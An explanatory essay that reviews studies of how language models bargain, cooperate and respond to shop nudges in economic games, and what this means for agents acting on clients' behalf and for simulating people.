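In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so textbook game theory predicts that the proposer will offer as little as possible.

People don't play this way. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, cite reviews of experiments in which proposers offered slightly more than 40% on average, and most often half. Responders often refuse low offers, which makes the textbook offer a bad one even for a selfish proposer. Suppose the sum is £10 and responders accept at these rates:

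| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| £0.10 | 10% | £0.99 |
| £1 | 20% | £1.80 |
| £2 | 40% | £3.20 |
| £3 | 70% | £4.90 |
| £4 | 90% | £5.40 |
| £5 | 100% | £5.00 |

An offer of £4 earns the proposer the most, and the textbook offer of 10p earns less than a fifth as much. Even a proposer who is as selfish as the theory assumes can earn less by expecting the responder to be equally selfish.

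The best offer depends on who the responders are. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused even low offers, while responders in two groups in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half the money. If 95% of responders would accept £1.50 out of £10, that offer would earn the proposer £8.08 on average, while a £4 offer could earn at most £6.

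Whether people reject a low offer also depends on what they lose by refusing. Lu and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment with 112 people in which the proposer could split 100 points equally or offer less. If the responder refused the lower offer, both players got 10 points. When the lower offer was 15 points, 81% of people accepted it, so it earned the proposer about 71 points on average, compared with 50 for an equal split. An agent that had learned only that "people reject low offers" would have offered too much here.

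### What language models offer

Araujo and Uhlig tested six language models with sums from $10 to $10,000. In each game, the model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was a person or another AI system.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
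| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Only two of the six gave away more than half on average. Llama 3.3 70B's average looks the most human, but it combines two very different behaviours. With $10 at stake, the model offered roughly 90% when playing for itself and 20% when advising a person, according to one of the researchers' statistical models.

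GPT-5 mini's advice came closest to the textbook strategy. When it advised a person splitting $10 with another person, it recommended offering only about 3%. If people refuse anything below 25%, as the researchers assumed, following the model's advice across all the sums tested would have cost the client about 92% of what she could have earned. That figure is rough because real responders don't share a single cut-off, but few people in these experiments would have been happy with 3%.

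Generous models waste money in the opposite way, by offering more than the responder needed to accept. In one game, Mistral told its client to keep $1 and offer $9 to make sure an AI opponent would accept. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful causes such offers. That is plausible but unconfirmed, because they didn't test the same models before that training.

### Predicting people and choosing a move

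A bargaining agent has to predict the other side and then choose its own move. Lu and colleagues' results show how an agent can fail at either. They compared models with the same 112 people in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The table gives two of the six sets of payoffs and what a first player would earn on average against those people, calculated from how often they cooperated in reply.

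| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Points each if both cooperate | 45 | 75 |
| Points each if both betray | 15 | 30 |
| Points for a lone betrayer, and for the player betrayed | 90 and 10 | 80 and 20 |
| Average earnings from cooperating first | 15 | 48 |
| Average earnings from betraying first | 23 | 32 |
| People who cooperated first | 18% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% |

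A selfish agent that understood these people would betray in game A and cooperate in game B, where half of them reciprocated. People's choices shifted in that direction as the payoffs changed. GPT-4o cooperated almost every time in both games, while o4-mini, a small model trained to reason step by step, never cooperated in either.

In game B, o4-mini wrongly predicted that few players would reward cooperation. Betrayal would have earned more if that had been true. A more accurate prediction of people's behaviour would have corrected its choice without requiring it to copy them. However, the instructions didn't specify whether the other participant was a person, so o4-mini may have been predicting the behaviour of a different sort of opponent.

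GPT-4o had a different problem. It cooperated in game A even though its own predictions implied that betraying would earn about 39 points and cooperating about 32. Some clients would approve, but an agent shouldn't give up a client's money on principle unless the client shares that principle.

GPT-4o's response to betrayal depended on how the researchers worded the instructions. When they gave it the instructions written for human participants, it cooperated 95% of the time after the other player betrayed it. When they rewrote the instructions for a machine, that fell to 2%, compared with 6% for people. Whether a developer concluded that the agent was easy to exploit could therefore depend on which version they tested.

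### A different model for each job

The model that best predicts people's decisions may not be the best agent. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compares how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round. In another, a seller who was paid for every sale described products to a buyer, who decided whether to believe the descriptions.

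The researchers gave each model the history of a game up to a person's decision and measured the probability it assigned to each option. They then checked how closely these probabilities tracked what people did. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to answer as a selfish or emotional person, hardly changed the result.

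In games with a single round, the post-trained model won 57 comparisons and the base model 14. The same reversal occurred within the repeated games. In the first round of the division game, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. The researchers' explanation is that people facing a simple, isolated choice often act roughly in line with theory, but after a few rounds they start to retaliate, return favours and protect their reputations. Post-training seems to make models underpredict this behaviour.

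This suggests that a bargaining agent could use a post-trained model to predict the other side's first response, a base model to predict later ones, and a post-trained model to choose its own moves. The researchers measured only prediction and did not test such an agent. The people were also playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, so they might react differently to a human opponent or an openly artificial one.

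An agent that predicts people well can also take more from those with the worst alternatives. If it works for a landlord and infers that a tenant has to move by Friday, it can predict that she will accept a rent she can barely afford. Even a correct prediction doesn't settle whether the agent should ask for that rent. The agent's developer has to set limits on such behaviour, because the agent takes instructions from the landlord, not the tenant.

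### Agents that stop contributing

In a public goods game, each member of a group can put money into a common pot, which then grows and is shared equally. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. Each agent got 20 tokens a round, and the pot grew by 60%. If all seven used the same pot, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed (1.6/7), although the group as a whole gained 0.6. Agents could also join a version of the game in which members paid to reward or punish one another.

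The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Agents running on two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, did this 69% and 51% of the time. Agents running on four models that weren't trained to reason, including GPT-4o, never did. The free riders also ended up with fewer tokens. Agents running on o1-mini averaged 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 they would each have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished, while those running on GPT-4o averaged 48.1.

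The results are less clear than the paper's title, which attributes free riding to reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini had 7% free riders at its low setting, none at medium and 30% at high. Something else about how OpenAI trained the o1 models may explain much of the difference.

Even the most cooperative agents differed from people. In the human experiment that inspired this one, people punished more often than they rewarded. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people did but used rewards almost exclusively. That works in a group of copies that all contribute, but in a group of agents and people, a person who contributed nothing might never be punished.

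Most of these models are now old, but Affonso's tests showed that newer ones still differ widely in how much they cooperate. A developer therefore has to test the exact model that will do the bargaining, and test it again after each update.

### Agents that shops can steer

A nudge is a change in how options are presented, such as a pre-ticked box, that affects what people choose without removing any option. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight language models with people in a simplified shopping game. Players choose one of several baskets, each containing hidden quantities of prizes. They lose points for each quantity they uncover, so they have to find a good basket without looking at everything.

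In one version, the game offered one basket as the default. People chose that basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people, at around 90%. Following the default usually helped, because the experimenters made the basket with the most prizes the default. With the default, GPT-4o mini's average score rose from 143 points to 180, and people's from 161 to 175.

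In another version, the game began by suggesting a basket picked at random and revealing its largest quantity. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. People earned about 172 points, much the same as without suggestions, while no model averaged more than 159. GPT-4o had matched people without suggestions, earning 171.

The title slightly overstates the finding. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched 34% of the time, but o3-mini switched only 15% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 13%. How much a nudge affects an agent therefore depends on both the nudge and the model. Showing the models examples of human play made some search more like people, but they remained sensitive to nudges.

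The experimenters' default was usually good for the player, but a shop can choose defaults that are good for the shop. An agent that accepts whatever the page recommends lets the seller decide how part of the client's budget is spent. Making the agent only as suggestible as a person would help, but human behaviour is a poor target because people also follow suggestions that don't suit them. The agent should choose a suggested product only when it is better for the client than the alternatives.

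A developer can test this by giving the agent 200 shopping lists twice, with the same products and prices but different defaults, labels and page order. If 30 orders change, that is 15%, but some of those changes may come from the model's own randomness. To estimate the effect of the shop's presentation, the developer should also run the lists twice with identical pages and subtract the percentage of orders that change between those runs. The products should include real trade-offs, because an agent that resists a bad default may still follow one when the choice is close.

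An agent that resists nudges can still negotiate badly. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of consumer markets by Zhu and colleagues in which language-model agents overpaid in negotiations. A test of a shopping agent should therefore record the final price as well as the product.

### Which of a client's habits should the agent keep?

Suppose a client always buys the same expensive coffee, refuses to use a shop that doubled its prices during a flood, and often pays for delivery insurance. All three habits cost her money. The coffee is probably a settled taste, the boycott expresses a concern about fairness, and she may buy the insurance because the shop ticked the box for her. More records of her choices won't confirm these explanations, because behaviour alone can't distinguish values from mistakes.

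The agent can learn more if the records include different presentations of the same choice. Suppose she took the insurance in 34 of 40 orders when the box was already ticked and in 6 of 40 when it wasn't. An agent that copied her overall rate would buy it half the time, which doesn't match her behaviour in either situation. The agent can infer from these records that the ticked box strongly affects her choice, but not whether she wants insurance.

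To find out, the agent can show her both wordings together, "insurance included, remove to save £3" and "add insurance for £3". It can point out that she usually accepts the default in whichever one she sees, and ask what she would like in future. If she says she never wanted the insurance, the agent should stop buying it.

She may not know, however. In the lung-cancer experiment, many people could see that they had contradicted themselves but not which answer to change. The order and wording of the agent's question may also affect her answer. The agent could therefore ask again a few weeks later with the options reversed, and treat her answer as settled only if it stays the same. If she keeps changing her mind, the agent can reasonably choose the cheaper option when the decision is about a £3 charge, but it should leave a decision about a pension to her.

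A settled taste should stay the same when the options are reworded, and usually when the person learns the price. The agent could tell her that the coffee costs £90 a year more than a similar one and offer her a sample of the cheaper brand. She might switch, or she might keep the old one because she likes the tin. If the agent then overruled her, it would replace her taste with its own idea of good value.

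Concern for fairness is easy to mistake for error because both lose people money. In Lu and colleagues' human data, 60% of proposers chose the equal split when they could have offered 15 points. On average, people expected 72% of responders to accept 15 points. At that rate, the offer would have earned proposers about 64 points, compared with 50 from the equal split. Many of these proposers therefore seem to have given up points for fairness, though some may have been more pessimistic than average or unwilling to gamble.

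An agent could separate these motives by asking its client what she would offer if she knew the other side would accept. If she still wants an equal split, she isn't acting out of fear of refusal. It could ask a client who is receiving an offer whether she would take £2 if a lottery had divided the £10. Someone who would take £2 from a lottery but refuse it from a person who kept £8 objects to how that person treated her. GPT-5 mini would accept that person's £2 on her behalf, which would probably annoy her.

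Refusing low offers can also earn an agent more money in the long run. Sellers who learn that an agent accepts anything will offer it 10p, but if they learn that it always refuses less than £3, a selfish seller will offer £3. Any single refusal looks irrational, because the agent gets nothing from that deal. The policy works only if the other side knows about it and believes it, so it is a better reason for refusing in a market where the same firms meet every week than in a one-off sale.

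Once the client has decided, a one-word instruction may not be enough. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,700 ultimatum games of up to five rounds between agents told to be greedy, fair or selfless. Two fair agents always reached a deal. Greedy and selfless agents almost always chose strategies that matched their instructions, but the splits fell short of what the researchers expected from greedy or selfless people. The researchers set those expectations themselves from earlier studies, so the size of the gap means little. Still, a client who wants her agent to bargain hard should give it a figure and check the amounts it agrees to.

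Asking about every purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If 300 purchases a year fall into a dozen types, asking twice about each type takes 24 questions. The client could answer the questions about expensive or frequent purchases first, and the agent could follow her past choices for the rest until it has a reason to ask.

### Where reproducing mistakes is the purpose

Researchers who use language models to simulate people need the models to make the mistakes that a shopping agent should avoid. A simulated shopper who reads every page carefully is useless for estimating how many people will leave a box ticked. The drift that Binz and colleagues measured with Psych-201 matters most for this kind of research.

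*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez et al., 2025) used language models to repeat an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played single-round games with 121 different sets of payoffs. The visitors cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 40% and Qwen2.5 7B 57%. The two models' averages were about equally far from the human one, but Llama cooperated more in roughly the same games as people did, while Qwen stayed close to the game-theoretic equilibrium.

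When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. Its choices resembled people's only after the researchers made it reason through the payoffs and used a second model to filter out illogical answers. They developed this procedure while comparing the results with the human data, which makes the match less impressive. They have registered predictions for games that people haven't yet played, which will be a fairer test. All the games had one round, and post-trained models predict people relatively well in such games, so the method may not work for longer negotiations.

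A model that outperforms people can be a bad stand-in for them. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests, and most of the models scored higher. In a betting task, people staked little when the odds were 6 to 4 and much more when they were 9 to 1, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% at all odds. A regulator who used those two models to test a warning about risky bets would learn very little about gamblers.

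Negotiation training needs realistic mistakes for the same reason. A trainee who practises against GPT-5 mini could learn that the other side accepts almost anything, and then insult a real customer with a poor offer. One who practises against Mistral could learn to give away half every time. The trainer should compare how often the simulated opponent and real customers refuse offers at several prices, and check how the opponent reacts over several rounds to a broken promise or a sudden concession.

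A training opponent doesn't always have to be typical. If one customer in 50 loses his temper and walks out over a small sum, a trainee might need weeks of realistic practice to meet such a customer once or twice. The trainer can include one in every fifth session, as long as the trainee knows that they are rarer in real life.
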